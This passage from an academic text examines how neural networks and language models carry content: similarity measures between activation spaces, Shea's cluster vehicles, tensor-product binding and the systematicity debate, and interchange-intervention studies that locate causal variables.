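The philosopher Paul Churchland's theory of content, which Fodor and Ernest Lepore called state-space semantics, fits results like these. In this theory, each unit in a layer supplies one dimension of a space, each pattern of activity is a point in that space, and nearby points have similar contents. *The View from Vector Space* (Stein 2014) describes one of Churchland's favourite examples, a network that learned to tell faces from other things and male faces from female ones, and to recognise named people in different photographs.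 The network represents a particular face by a point in the space, without an internal sentence.

Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that the theory compares positions only within a single space. To say that two people have similar concepts, one must first know that their spaces have the same dimensions with the same meanings, but the theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning. The problem is especially clear for networks, because a layer with three units and a layer with ten have different numbers of dimensions, and the units of one NETtalk network had no identifiable counterparts in another.

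Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that comparing two networks doesn't require matching their dimensions. They proposed showing both networks the same inputs, measuring the distance between every pair of activation points within each network, and correlating the two lists of distances. With m inputs, each list has m(m − 1)/2 entries.

Four inputs are enough to show how this works. Suppose that three networks receive two reds and two blues, and that their hidden units take on these values:

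| Input | Network X | Network Y | Network Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimson | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 8) | (0, 0) |
| Scarlet | (0, 3) | (3, 6, 14) | (4, 0) |
| Navy | (4, 0) | (8, 4, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Azure | (4, 3) | (11, 10, 6) | (4, 3) |

The six distances in each network are then:

| Pair | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimson and scarlet | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Crimson and navy | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Crimson and azure | 5 | 15 | 5 |
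| Scarlet and navy | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Scarlet and azure | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Navy and azure | 3 | 9 | 4 |

To correlate two lists a and b, subtract each list's average from its entries and calculate

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)²)

For X and Y this is 12/√(4 × 36) = 1, the highest possible value, even though Y has an extra unit and very different numbers. Y's points form the same rectangle as X's, but three times as large and tilted into a third dimension. Rotating, reflecting or shifting a set of points doesn't change the distances between them, and correlation is unaffected by differences of scale.

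Network Z uses the same four positions as X, with scarlet and navy swapped. Crimson's nearest neighbour is now navy, so Z pairs each red with a blue. Its correlation with X is still 2/√(4 × 4) = 0.5, so a moderate correlation is poor evidence that two networks group their inputs in the same way.

### The colour experiments

Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In their first experiment, every network had three hidden units and received the samples in one of four codes, which the researchers compared to the sense organs of different species. Three codes expressed measurements of the light at 12 wavelengths as plain numbers, binary digits or bumps of activity across groups of units. The fourth gave only the sample's position in the list, which carried some information about colour because the list was sorted by colour.

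Correlations were above 0.87 between networks that used the same code but started from different weights, and above 0.8 between networks trained on different codes for the light measurements. The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, and networks with one or two failed to learn the task. For the others, trained on the light measurements, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934, while their correlation with the input patterns averaged only 0.232. So the hidden layers weren't copying the input, and the number of dimensions had little effect on how they arranged it. This is strong evidence against the claim that one can't compare spaces of different dimensions.

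The agreement between "species" is less impressive. The plain numbers and the bumps correlated at nearly 1 before any training, and the binary code correlated at about 0.6 with both. A harder test is to compare networks trained on light with networks trained on list positions. In the second experiment, the correlation between these was only about 0.3, although both kinds of network were learning to name the same colours. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was probably because these networks had less training than those in the first experiment, where the correlation was higher.

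In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) reports that Fodor and Lepore objected in 1999 that nothing can count as similarity of content unless something would count as identity, and that layers with different numbers of units can't have identical contents. Shea answers that a correlation of 1 would count as identity, even if networks hardly ever reach it. He adds that extra units rule out identical contents only if each unit contributes its own content, which he sees no reason to believe.

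However, distances can't settle what a network's states are about, because four musical notes could differ from one another by the same amounts as the four colours. Laakso and Cottrell avoid the problem by labelling each point with the input that caused it. Churchland, who adopted their approach in 1998, made a point's content depend on its causal relations to the outside world as well as its position among other points.

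Comparisons of this kind have since become routine. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* argues that researchers now have too many competing measures of similarity, and names one geometric method, centred kernel alignment, as the standard choice in machine learning. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that a related method can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanism, because two systems can arrange their inputs similarly and still compute their answers differently.

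### Shea's clusters

Many connectionists assumed that each hidden unit represents some feature of the input and that a pattern of activity represents a combination of these features. Shea calls this the microfeatural assumption and thinks it picks out the wrong vehicles. A typical hidden unit responds to a mix of unrelated inputs, so its content would be a long list of alternatives. Adding one unit to a layer would also change the content of every pattern. On this assumption, even an untrained network with random weights would have contents.

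Shea proposes that the vehicles are clusters of hidden-layer activity patterns. To find them, a researcher plots the trained network's hidden-layer activity for each training input that it handles correctly. The points often gather in separate regions, and on the bolder version of Shea's proposal, all the patterns in one region count as the same vehicle. He compares this to the way a digital computer treats any voltage from 0 to about 1.4 volts as a 0. The content of a cluster is the property shared by the inputs that produce it, provided this property distinguishes them from the inputs that produce other clusters and is relevant to the network's task.

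Shea's main reason for thinking that clusters have content is that networks often give the right answer for inputs that differ from everything in the training set, and these inputs often fall into existing clusters. He thinks the best explanation is that the new input shares a property with the old ones and that the cluster tracks that property. If an input falls into the cluster without having the property, the network misrepresents it. In principle, this meets Harding's requirement that a representation be capable of error.

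NETtalk's output units code features that many sounds share, although Shea describes each unit as standing for one sound. The separation of vowels from consonants is therefore weaker evidence than he suggests that the hidden layer developed this classification by itself. Shea's better example is a network by Geoffrey Hinton that answered questions about family relationships. It became sensitive to people's age and nationality, which the training data didn't specify.

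The vowel cluster also raises a difficulty, because the patterns in it can't all have the same effect. NETtalk's output layer receives only the hidden layer's activity, so if they did, the network would pronounce "bet" and "boat" with the same vowel. Shea accepts that there can be clusters within clusters, each with its own content. That is reasonable, but it means that the vehicle for "vowel" contains the vehicles for particular vowels. It also leaves open how many vehicles NETtalk has, because a researcher can cut the tree into any number of groups from 2 to 79.

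Distance can also be misleading. If the weights from two hidden units to the next layer are 10 and 0.1, the same change in activity has a hundred times more effect on that layer when it occurs in the first unit than in the second. Shea suggests correcting for this by considering how much a distance affects the next layer.

In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) again urged philosophers to say explicitly what they take the vehicles to be. More recently, he has written that computation over regions of activation space can explain deep neural networks as well as brains. But the clusters in his thesis have no meaningful parts. The vowel cluster means roughly "this is a vowel", and no part of it stands for "this". Shea also says that his account doesn't extend to concepts, which combine to form thoughts, so clusters don't support the classical claim that complex vehicles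 have parts.

### Do clusters answer eliminativism?

Shea takes eliminativism to be the claim that the contents of people's cognitive states will turn out to be quite unlike those in everyday explanations. He replies that clusters have familiar contents, such as vowels, and that networks with different weights can share them. This is a good answer to Ramsey and colleagues' complaint that networks with the same knowledge have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe.

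The cluster analysis doesn't answer Ramsey and colleagues' argument from propositional modularity, which concerns lasting beliefs that a person can gain or lose one at a time. NETtalk has activity in its vowel cluster only while it is reading a vowel, and Ramsey and colleagues refused to identify beliefs with activity patterns because they are temporary in this way. The network's disposition to enter the cluster does last, but the analysis doesn't show that anyone could remove that disposition and leave the others intact. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added random changes to the weights and found that small ones had little effect, while larger ones gradually made the network worse. This shows that NETtalk tolerates damage, but random changes don't test whether a targeted one could remove a single cluster.

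### Vehicles that depend on the environment

An activation space contains infinitely many regions, and Shea's theory uses the training inputs to pick out the ones that count as vehicles. A researcher who fed NETtalk random strings of letters would probably find different clusters in the same network. So the inputs, which come from outside the network, help determine which of its states count as the same vehicle.

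In his thesis, Shea accepts this only in a weak form. The patterns of activity are inside the network and would be there whatever its surroundings were. The surroundings only help to sort the patterns into types. He also requires the patterns of each type to have something internal in common, because otherwise the theory couldn't explain why a state with a given content has similar effects each time it occurs. He rejects the idea that vehicles extend into the surroundings. He thinks it unlikely that the surroundings determine how a system divides into parts, but he can't rule it out.

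Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, gives an example that seems to go further. A device receives two screens of coloured shapes. It cuts each shape into as many pieces as there are shapes on the other screen, then merges the pieces in pairs, one from each screen. Suppose the left screen has 2 shapes with a total area of 6, and the right has 3 shapes with a total area of 5. Each screen yields 6 pieces, so the output is 6 shapes with a total area of 11. The device has multiplied the numbers of shapes, 2 and 3, and added their total areas, 6 and 5.

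If a printer uses the device to work out how much ink two patterns need, the areas are the vehicles and the number of shapes is irrelevant. If a teacher uses it to show children how to multiply, each shape counts as one unit, whatever its size. Shea concludes that vehicle individuation is partly externalist, but he still requires every vehicle type to correspond to a type that can be specified from the inside, as area and number both can.

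This is compatible with internalism about vehicles, if internalism means that vehicles lie wholly inside the system. *Socially Extended Cognition and Shared Intentionality* separates the claim that mental phenomena are inside a thinker from the claim that they don't depend on anything outside. Shea keeps the claim about location but gives up full independence. *A Critique of Varitel Semantics* (2021), which is sympathetic to enactivism, criticises Shea for still looking, in his later theory, for internal vehicles to match with outer patterns.

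Shea's account is a bigger problem for the classical view, because Fodor held that computational states depend only on local properties, whereas on Shea's account two physically identical devices can perform different computations. The account also raises a practical problem. A researcher who had all of a network's weights but knew nothing about its task or training data could calculate its output for any input without knowing which regions of activity were its vehicles.

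A strict internalist could answer that the device always contains both areas and numbers, and that its use only determines which of them interest people. But then the choice of vehicles would depend on an observer's purposes, as the deflationist believes. Shea's position is more robust for a realist, because how a device connects to its surroundings does not depend on anyone's interests.

### Structural resemblance

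Churchland thought a point's position among other points partly fixes its content. O'Brien (1998), in *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content*, went further and argued that connectionism is committed to a resemblance theory of content, because the vehicles and the processing in networks are so closely related. The resemblance is structural. Relations among the vehicles mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground, so the activity that represents red needn't be red. O'Brien and Opie, in *Radical Connectionism*, argue that such vehicles can have highly abstract contents even though they aren't symbols.

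NETtalk shows the appeal of explaining representation by structural resemblance. Similar consonants produce similar patterns of activity in its hidden layer, and when the network makes a mistake, it often substitutes a similar sound. For example, it confuses the "th" in "thesis" with the "th" in "these", but rarely a vowel with a consonant. Structural resemblance makes these errors unsurprising, since similar patterns of activity tend to produce similar outputs. Classical symbols usually have arbitrary shapes, so a classical theorist would have to explain the errors differently.

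The standard objection is that almost any set of things matches many others under some relation, which is why Shea calls this kind of structural match an "extremely undemanding" condition. Network X's four points match the two reds and two blues, but they match four towns at the corners of a 30 km by 40 km rectangle just as well. The resemblance alone therefore doesn't make the network represent colours rather than towns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, dissatisfaction with similarity theories helped prompt the modern interest in causal ones.

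Defenders can require the system to use the resemblance. Under Mallory's condition, a distance between activations carries content only if some operation in the network uses that distance. On a strict reading, NETtalk fails this condition, because its output layer responds to one pattern at a time and never compares two. A looser reading would require only that nearby patterns have similar effects, but nearly every network meets that requirement to some extent. On either reading, something else has to make the patterns represent sounds. In NETtalk, the obvious candidate is the training, which rewarded correct pronunciation.

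On Shea's theory, the arrangement of points therefore helps to identify the vehicles but isn't part of what they mean. Suppose two networks both have clusters for the five colours, but one places purple next to blue and the other places it next to red. The clusters have the same contents on Shea's theory but different contents on a resemblance theory. Shea's verdict better explains why both networks name colours correctly. But if noise disturbed their hidden units, one network would tend to mistake purple for blue and the other would tend to mistake it for red, and the contents Shea assigns wouldn't explain this difference.

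## Sentence structure held in a single vector

The vowel cluster in NETtalk stands for one property and has no meaningful parts. The thought that John loves Mary does seem to have meaningful parts, because rearranging them gives the thought that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that a neural network can explain how people think such thoughts only if it implements a classical symbol system. Several researchers replied with networks that hold a whole sentence in one pattern of activity, and the dispute since then has been about whether such a pattern really has parts.

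### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system as one that has complex representations, whose meaning depends on the meanings of their parts and how the parts fit together, and processes that respond to that structure. Their example is a machine that writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. An inscription of "A&B" on the tape literally contains an inscription of "A". They contrast this machine with a small network in which one node stands for A&B, another stands for A, and activity in the first excites the second. Although its label has parts, the A&B node has none, and the network would run the same way under any other labels.

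Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. To think something is to be in a state that represents it.
3. The best explanation of why these abilities go together is that the two states consist of the same parts, arranged differently.
4. In a connectionist network, the states that have content cause one another but don't contain one another.
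5. So the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps as an implementation of a classical system.

To support the opening premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine someone who learns English by memorising an enormous phrase book. This person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers are never like that. The premise is weaker than the older claim that people can think infinitely many thoughts, which many connectionists rejected.

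The inference to shared parts is more vulnerable. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, points out that an inference to the best explanation fails if a better explanation turns up. Fodor and Pylyshyn infer the parts from the pattern of people's abilities, and they say in a footnote that a representation's complexity doesn't follow from the complexity of its content, so Hurley's charge that such arguments confuse vehicle with content is unfair to them. But Hurley also offers a rival explanation of that pattern, which is that a network could become systematic by taking part in a systematic language.

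Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, attacks the premise about networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue from a network with one unit per concept, then say that replacing each unit with a pattern over many units changes nothing. They are right that a pattern can be spread over many units without having constituents, which they define as parts that have content themselves, but other patterns can still have them. Chalmers says that the argument, as stated, would show that no network can have constituents, not even one that implements a Turing machine, and everyone agrees that such networks are possible.

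Fodor made the demand for containment explicit in a 1990 paper with Brian McLaughlin, which Aydede quotes in *Language of Thought*. They stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token an expression is to produce an instance of it. So whenever a thinker has the complex vehicle for "John loves Mary", the vehicle for "John" must also be present.

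### Binding John to a role

The simplest way to put two items into one pattern is to add them, but this loses their order. If the pattern for John is (2, 1) and the pattern for Mary is (1, 3), the sum is (3, 4) whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John.

Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, keeps the order by multiplying each item, or filler, by a pattern for its role before adding. Let the roles be

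lover = (1, 1), loved = (1, −1)

The multiplication is the outer product from the three-pair store, with roles as keys and fillers as values. There the resulting table consisted of weights, but here it consists of the activations of four units:

lover with John: rows (2, 1), (2, 1)  
loved with Mary: rows (1, 3), (−1, −3)  
sum: rows (3, 4), (1, −2)

We can find the lover by multiplying the lover pattern by the table and dividing by 2, the sum of the squares of that pattern's entries. The columns give 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 − 2 = 2, and dividing by 2 gives (2, 1), which is John. The loved pattern gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 + 2 = 6, and dividing by 2 gives (1, 3), which is Mary.

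| Sentence | Top row | Bottom row | Reading for lover | Reading for loved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (3, 4) | (1, −2) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Mary loves John | (3, 4) | (−1, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |

The top row is the sum of the patterns for the two people, and the bottom row is the lover's pattern minus the loved one's. Neither row is the pattern for John or for Mary.

In this example, the verb is built into the roles. A system that treated "loves" as a third filler would need a third role. Its role patterns would then need at least three numbers each, and the whole sentence at least six units. Embedding one sentence in another takes even more units, because the filler is then a whole table. With roles of two numbers, each level of embedding doubles the number of units.

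### Present parts and recoverable parts

Van Gelder's 1990 distinction between concatenative and functional structure describes how this table differs from a written sentence. A written sentence has concatenative structure, which means that its parts are present in it. The table has functional structure, which means that reliable processes can build it from its parts and recover them from it, but the parts needn't be present in the table itself. A simpler example is coding the pair 3 and 5 as 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. One can recover the pair by counting how many times 1944 can be divided by 2 and by 3, although neither a 3 nor a 5 occurs in "1944".

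Tensor products can have either kind of structure. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the top row of the table would be John's pattern, (2, 1), and the bottom row would be Mary's, (1, 3), so the two patterns would be concatenated. Smolensky notes that his method includes such localised schemes as special cases.

Moving between the two versions only changes the axes of the activation space, and the next layer's weights can undo the change. Suppose a later unit should receive the first number in the lover's pattern, which is 2. In the concatenative version, it receives this number from the top-left unit. In the distributed version, it receives half the activation of each unit in the left column, and ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 is also 2. If the weights are adjusted in this way, every later unit receives the same totals in both versions, so the two networks behave identically. It is therefore hard to see why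 the vehicle for John would do causal work in one network but not the other.

Aydede reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that a system has a language of thought if its representations have combinatorial structure and its processes respond to that structure, and that containment is only one way to implement this. Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition supports him, since it requires the physical counterparts of symbols and of their arrangement to cause the system's behaviour, but leaves the form of these counterparts largely open. On his view, if the networks that connectionists offered as alternatives to the language of thought worked, they would be new examples of it. In 1997 he thought nobody yet knew whether processes could respond to the structure of representations that lack explicit parts.

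### Actives into passives

Chalmers had already reported an experiment on that question in 1990, using two networks. The encoder, a design by Jordan Pollack, compresses three patterns of 13 units each into a single pattern of 13 units and learns to recover the originals from it. Because the compressed pattern is the same size as each original, the encoder can take it as an input again. It can therefore compress a sentence with several levels of structure into 13 units, whereas a tensor product grows with each level.

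Chalmers used 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", built from five possible words for each of subject, verb and object, along with their 125 passive counterparts. He trained the encoder until it could compress and recover all 250. He then trained a second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, to turn the compressed pattern for an active sentence into the compressed pattern for its passive. He trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs. For each of the other 50 active sentences, the second network's output decoded to the correct passive. Transforming passives into actives worked equally well.

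The second network never received the separate words. Chalmers concluded that a network can respond to structure without implementing a classical system, because a classical system must first extract the parts it operates on.

The four-unit table shows how an operation of this kind is possible. Keeping the top row and reversing the sign of the bottom row turns the table for "John loves Mary" into the table for "Mary loves John". This works for any two fillers, because the top row is always their sum and the bottom row their difference. No step computes the pattern for John or for Mary. Chalmers's network may have worked quite differently, but the example shows that a process can respond to a sentence's structure without first extracting its parts.

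The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The encoder had trained on every sentence, including those in the test, so only the second network was tested on new inputs. When Chalmers trained the encoder on a sample of the sentences instead, it generalised much less well. A follow-up paper, *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, attributes this mostly to his choice of codes for the words and reports that 100% generalisation is possible. The test sentences were also only new combinations of familiar words in familiar places. Each word filled a given place in 25 of the 125 active sentences, so a random training sample of 75 almost certainly included every word in every place. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the network can handle a word in a new place, as people easily do when they use a name as the object of a sentence after hearing it only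 as the subject.

Chalmers says that the experiment isn't a model of learning, since people don't need to see more than half of all possible sentences before they can form passives. He needed only one network that responds to structure and isn't a look-up table. He succeeds, because a look-up table would have failed on the 50 new sentences.

### The charge that recoverable parts do nothing

Fodor and McLaughlin replied to Smolensky that the constituents of a tensor product aren't present when the whole occurs, so they can't cause anything, and no process can be sensitive to them. They accused him of confusing a vector that has constituent structure with one that merely represents it. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) repeated the objection in response to the suggestion that vectors which encode classical trees solve the problem. Aydede observes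 that Fodor and McLaughlin never really argue that only explicit parts can be causes, but instead ask how else constituents could have effects.

Chalmers's experiment counts against them, but not decisively. The output depended on who was the subject, but a critic could say that the compressed vector as a whole produced it and that the vector's "subject part" is only a description. To answer this, a researcher has to change one supposed part, leave the rest alone and see whether the output changes accordingly.

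Researchers have since run such experiments on language models, which have to keep track of which facts belong to which people. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and a colleague used short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model should answer "Paris" when asked where Alice lives. They found that the model adds matching tags to its vectors for Alice and France, and a different matching pair to those for Bob and Thailand. When they swapped the tags without changing the rest of each vector, the model answered that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. They found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model they examined from the Pythia and LLaMA families.

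The tag is a vector added to another vector over the same units, so by Fodor and McLaughlin's standard it isn't there as a part. Yet changing it alone changes the answer in the way we would expect from its content. That is good evidence that recoverable parts can have causal effects. It also counts against the holist, who expects a change to one content to disturb many others.

Later work found that binding involves more than matching tags. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on ten binding tasks. In a typical task, a text says that Ann loves pie and gives similar facts about other people, and the model has to say who loves pie. The researchers used interchange interventions, copying activations from one text to another, and chose texts for which different mechanisms would lead to different answers. In short lists, the models found Ann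 mainly by her place in the order. In longer lists, this mechanism became unreliable for people in the middle, and the models supplemented it with two others, one that used the word "pie" and one that pointed directly to Ann. A causal model that combined all three mechanisms predicted the networks' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

A classical computer that stored "Ann loves pie" as an expression wouldn't fail to retrieve it just because it came seventh in a list of fifteen. The mixture of mechanisms better fits the account in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, in which networks approximate compositional ability through many soft constraints, without explicit symbols and rules. These examples also pair people with countries or foods, so a model could tell from the words alone which item fills which role. That makes them weaker evidence about "John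 loves Mary", where either person could be the lover.

### Could a network have failed to be systematic?

Fodor and McLaughlin had another objection, which doesn't depend on whether parts are causes. They granted that someone could wire a network to be able to represent aRb exactly when it can represent bRa. But the same architecture also lets someone wire one to be able to represent aRb exactly when it can represent the last of the Mohicans. Connectionists can show that systematic networks are possible, but they need to explain why human minds are always systematic.

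Chalmers answers that a human brain with slightly different wiring might not be systematic either, and that nobody thinks this makes human systematicity an accident. He thinks the relevant question is whether networks of the right kind would develop under normal conditions. He admits that connectionists had no account of that development in 1993.

The objection also applies to classical systems. A programmer could write a symbol system that allows "John" only before the verb, and it would have parts without being systematic. Parts alone therefore don't guarantee systematicity, and both sides also need an account of rules or learning. For language models, training on vast amounts of text is an obvious candidate, since anything that predicts English well has to handle both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". This is close to Hurley's suggestion that language itself supplies the structure.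 Training explains why a network would become systematic, but leaves open whether it does so by acquiring parts.

### Klein on simple formats

The philosopher Colin Klein takes a position between the two sides. According to Sprevak and Fallon, he argued in 2026 that language models can represent complex structures, such as those of sentences or of causes in the world, in formats that are remarkably simple compared with those humans use. A format is the structure of the vehicle itself. For example, a written description of a family tree represents a branching structure, but its format is a line of words.

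*What do Language Models Model?* (Klein 2025), an earlier draft, sets out an argument for this view. Klein defines a format by what one can do with it and what stays the same afterwards. A list adds order to the members of a set, and trees and graphs have more structure than a list. Klein thinks cognitive science has shown that human language needs more structure than a list has, and he asks whether a transformer, the standard design for language models, can provide it.

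A transformer keeps one vector for each word or word fragment and revises these vectors layer by layer. Klein looks for the format in this changing collection, called the residual stream, and bases his case on two mathematical facts about it. Let X be the list of input vectors, T the transformer and P any reordering. If every position can draw on every other, then

T(PX) = P T(X)

so shuffling the inputs merely shuffles the outputs. Models can tell "cats eat fish" from "fish eat cats" only because designers add information about position to the input vectors. By itself, the architecture treats its inputs as a bag of items.

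Models that generate text usually have a mask as well, which prevents each position from drawing on later ones. Write X[n] for the first n vectors of the input and R(X) for the residual stream after any given layer. Then, to a close approximation,

R(X[n]) = R(X)[n]

which means that later words never change the vectors for earlier ones. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in one and a noun in the other, but only the later words reveal this, and by then the vector for "fish" can't change. He concludes that the mask gives the residual stream an order, and hence the format of a list, but that the stream probably can't support trees.

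Klein's premises are sound, but they restrict only how the positions relate to one another. The vector for "giant" could still hold the structure of the whole sentence, with "fish" as a noun, whatever the vector for "fish" contains. Klein admits that this is possible but thinks it unlikely, because every position would then need to be able to hold arbitrarily complex structures, and he sees no obvious mechanism for that.

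His own definition of a format makes the alternative more plausible than he allows. He quotes a programming textbook on pairs, which says that any procedures that can join two items and later return each one are enough to implement a pair, whatever the underlying data. Tensor products have such procedures, and trees can be built from pairs of pairs. Chalmers's encoder stored small trees in 13 units, whereas the early model in Klein's examples has 768 numbers at every position.

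However, the fact that a vector can encode a tree doesn't show that the model uses one. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes the dimensions along which a medium can vary from those that the system's operations are sensitive to, and only the latter belong to the format. Interventions are therefore needed to determine whether language models use trees. The binding experiments don't settle the question in favour of Klein's opponents, because a list whose items carry matching tags would be enough to explain the results.

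Klein's contrast with human beings is also open to dispute. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (2026) suggests that the brain's language system may, like language models, encode many kinds of linguistic structure in a single high-dimensional space. Klein's reply to this general worry is that evidence for structured formats in human cognition comes from many areas, and that such formats would help a brain do more with limited energy. The defence is reasonable, but showing that people need trees would not show that networks lack them.

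The assumption that complex vehicles have parts therefore holds only in a weaker form. In this form, a complex vehicle has parts that researchers can recover and change one at a time, with the effects their contents predict. Fodor and McLaughlin's requirement that every part be explicitly present is too strong, because Chalmers's network responded to sentence structure without separate parts, and language models act on tags that have no units of their own. Language models meet the weaker standard for short lists of people and facts, but less reliably for long ones, and nobody has yet shown that they meet it for sentences in general.

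## A same-or-different network whose variables appear only after rotation

If the parts of a vehicle only have to be recoverable, whether a network has them depends largely on how much a researcher may transform its activations to recover them. A puzzle from animal psychology is a good test case because psychologists had already proposed a symbolic algorithm for solving it.

### The puzzle and the circuit

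The psychologist David Premack introduced the puzzle in 1983, which presents two pairs of objects and asks whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for a pair of circles and a pair of stars. It is also yes for a circle with a square and a star with a triangle, because the objects in each pair differ. It is no for a pair of circles and a star with a triangle. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that humans and chimpanzees can solve the puzzle, while pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can. Two-year-old children succeed only with explicit symbolic help. Some researchers concluded that the task needs a symbolic architecture and that neural networks would fail to generalise correctly.

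The proposed algorithm is a circuit with three identical gates. Each gate gives 1 if its two inputs match and 0 if they don't:

B₁ = same(A₁, A₂)  
B₂ = same(A₃, A₄)  
C = same(B₁, B₂)

In a thinker that runs this algorithm, B₁ and B₂ correspond to vehicles for the relations within the left and right pairs. The small hand-built network described earlier runs this algorithm, with two hidden units for B₁ and two for B₂.

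Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained networks on the puzzle instead. Each object was a list of random numbers, and each network had three hidden layers, with 16 units per layer in the smaller version. The networks gave perfect answers even for objects that were not in the training set, so the prediction that they couldn't generalise was wrong. But a network could give perfect answers without computing both B₁ and B₂. It could work out only the left relation and do everything else in one step, or it could pass the first object along and do all the comparing at the end.

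### Copying one part between two runs

An interchange intervention can distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a researcher suspects that some part P of a hidden layer does the work of B₁. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as two circles with a star and a triangle. Here B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on a source input, such as a circle and a square with two stars, and record the value of P. Here B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1, so the answer is again no.
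3. Run the base input again, replace the value of P with the recorded one, and let the later layers finish the calculation.
4. Make the same swap in the circuit. B₁ is now 0 and B₂ is still 0, so the circuit's answer is yes. Check whether the network also answers yes.

Neither input produces a yes on its own, so the network can't pass by repeating the answer from one of the two runs. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs, including pairs for which the swap should change nothing. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the circuit's answer. With only two possible answers, chance is about 50%.

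If the accuracy is perfect for every such swap, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for the interventions tested. In general, this means that there is a mapping τ from the network's states to the circuit's states such that

τ(network after intervention i) = circuit after intervention ω(i)

where ω(i) is the circuit's counterpart of i. The circuit then correctly describes what the network would do under these interventions as well as what it actually does. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement doesn't by itself locate each variable in the network. For that, the mapping must also assign each variable its own part of the network, with no overlap, which makes the circuit a constructive abstraction. This condition is close to the classical assumption that each content has a separable vehicle.

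### Rotating two units by hand

The parts need not be units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a two-unit network that computes "and", and a similar example works for the puzzle. Let a be 1 if the left pair match and 0 if they differ, and let b be the same for the right pair. Suppose that earlier layers have already worked out a and b, and that two hidden units mix them:

h₁ = 0.8a − 0.6b  
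h₂ = 0.6a + 0.8b

The next layer calculates d = 1.4h₁ − 0.2h₂, and the network outputs yes if d is between −0.5 and 0.5. Substituting for h₁ and h₂ gives d = a − b, so its output is always correct.

For the base input above, a is 1 and b is 0, so the hidden units are (0.8, 0.6). For the source input they are (−0.6, 0.8). Copying the left relation from the source should change the answer to yes, but copying either unit fails, and so does copying both. What works is to describe the same two numbers along different axes:

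y₁ = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂  
y₂ = −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂

This rotates the axes by about 37 degrees and gives y₁ = a and y₂ = b. In the new coordinates, the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1). Copying y₁ from the source into the base gives (0, 0), which is also (0, 0) in the original units, and the network outputs yes.

| Copied from the source | Hidden units afterwards | d | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | No |
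| h₁ | (−0.6, 0.6) | −0.96 | No |
| h₂ | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.96 | No |
| h₁ and h₂ | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1 | No |
| y₁ | (0, 0) | 0 | Yes |

The vehicle for the left relation is therefore a direction across both units, and, as with the tensor product, only the axes have changed.

### What the search found

In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it with a method they call distributed alignment search. They freeze the network's weights and use gradient descent to adjust the rotation until as many swaps as possible give the circuit's answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the general strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies distributed alignment search to language models.

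In the first hidden layer, the accuracies for the three candidate algorithms were as follows. The rotation figures are for the network with 16 units per layer and eight rotated dimensions for each variable:

| Variables in the algorithm | Learned rotation | Search over groups of units | Units closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left relation only | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
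| First object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Accuracy reached 0.88 with a single direction for each relation and 0.97 with two. In the second layer, no rotation exceeded 0.67 for the two relations, and by the third layer accuracy was close to chance. One explanation is that the later layers had already combined the two relations into the answer.

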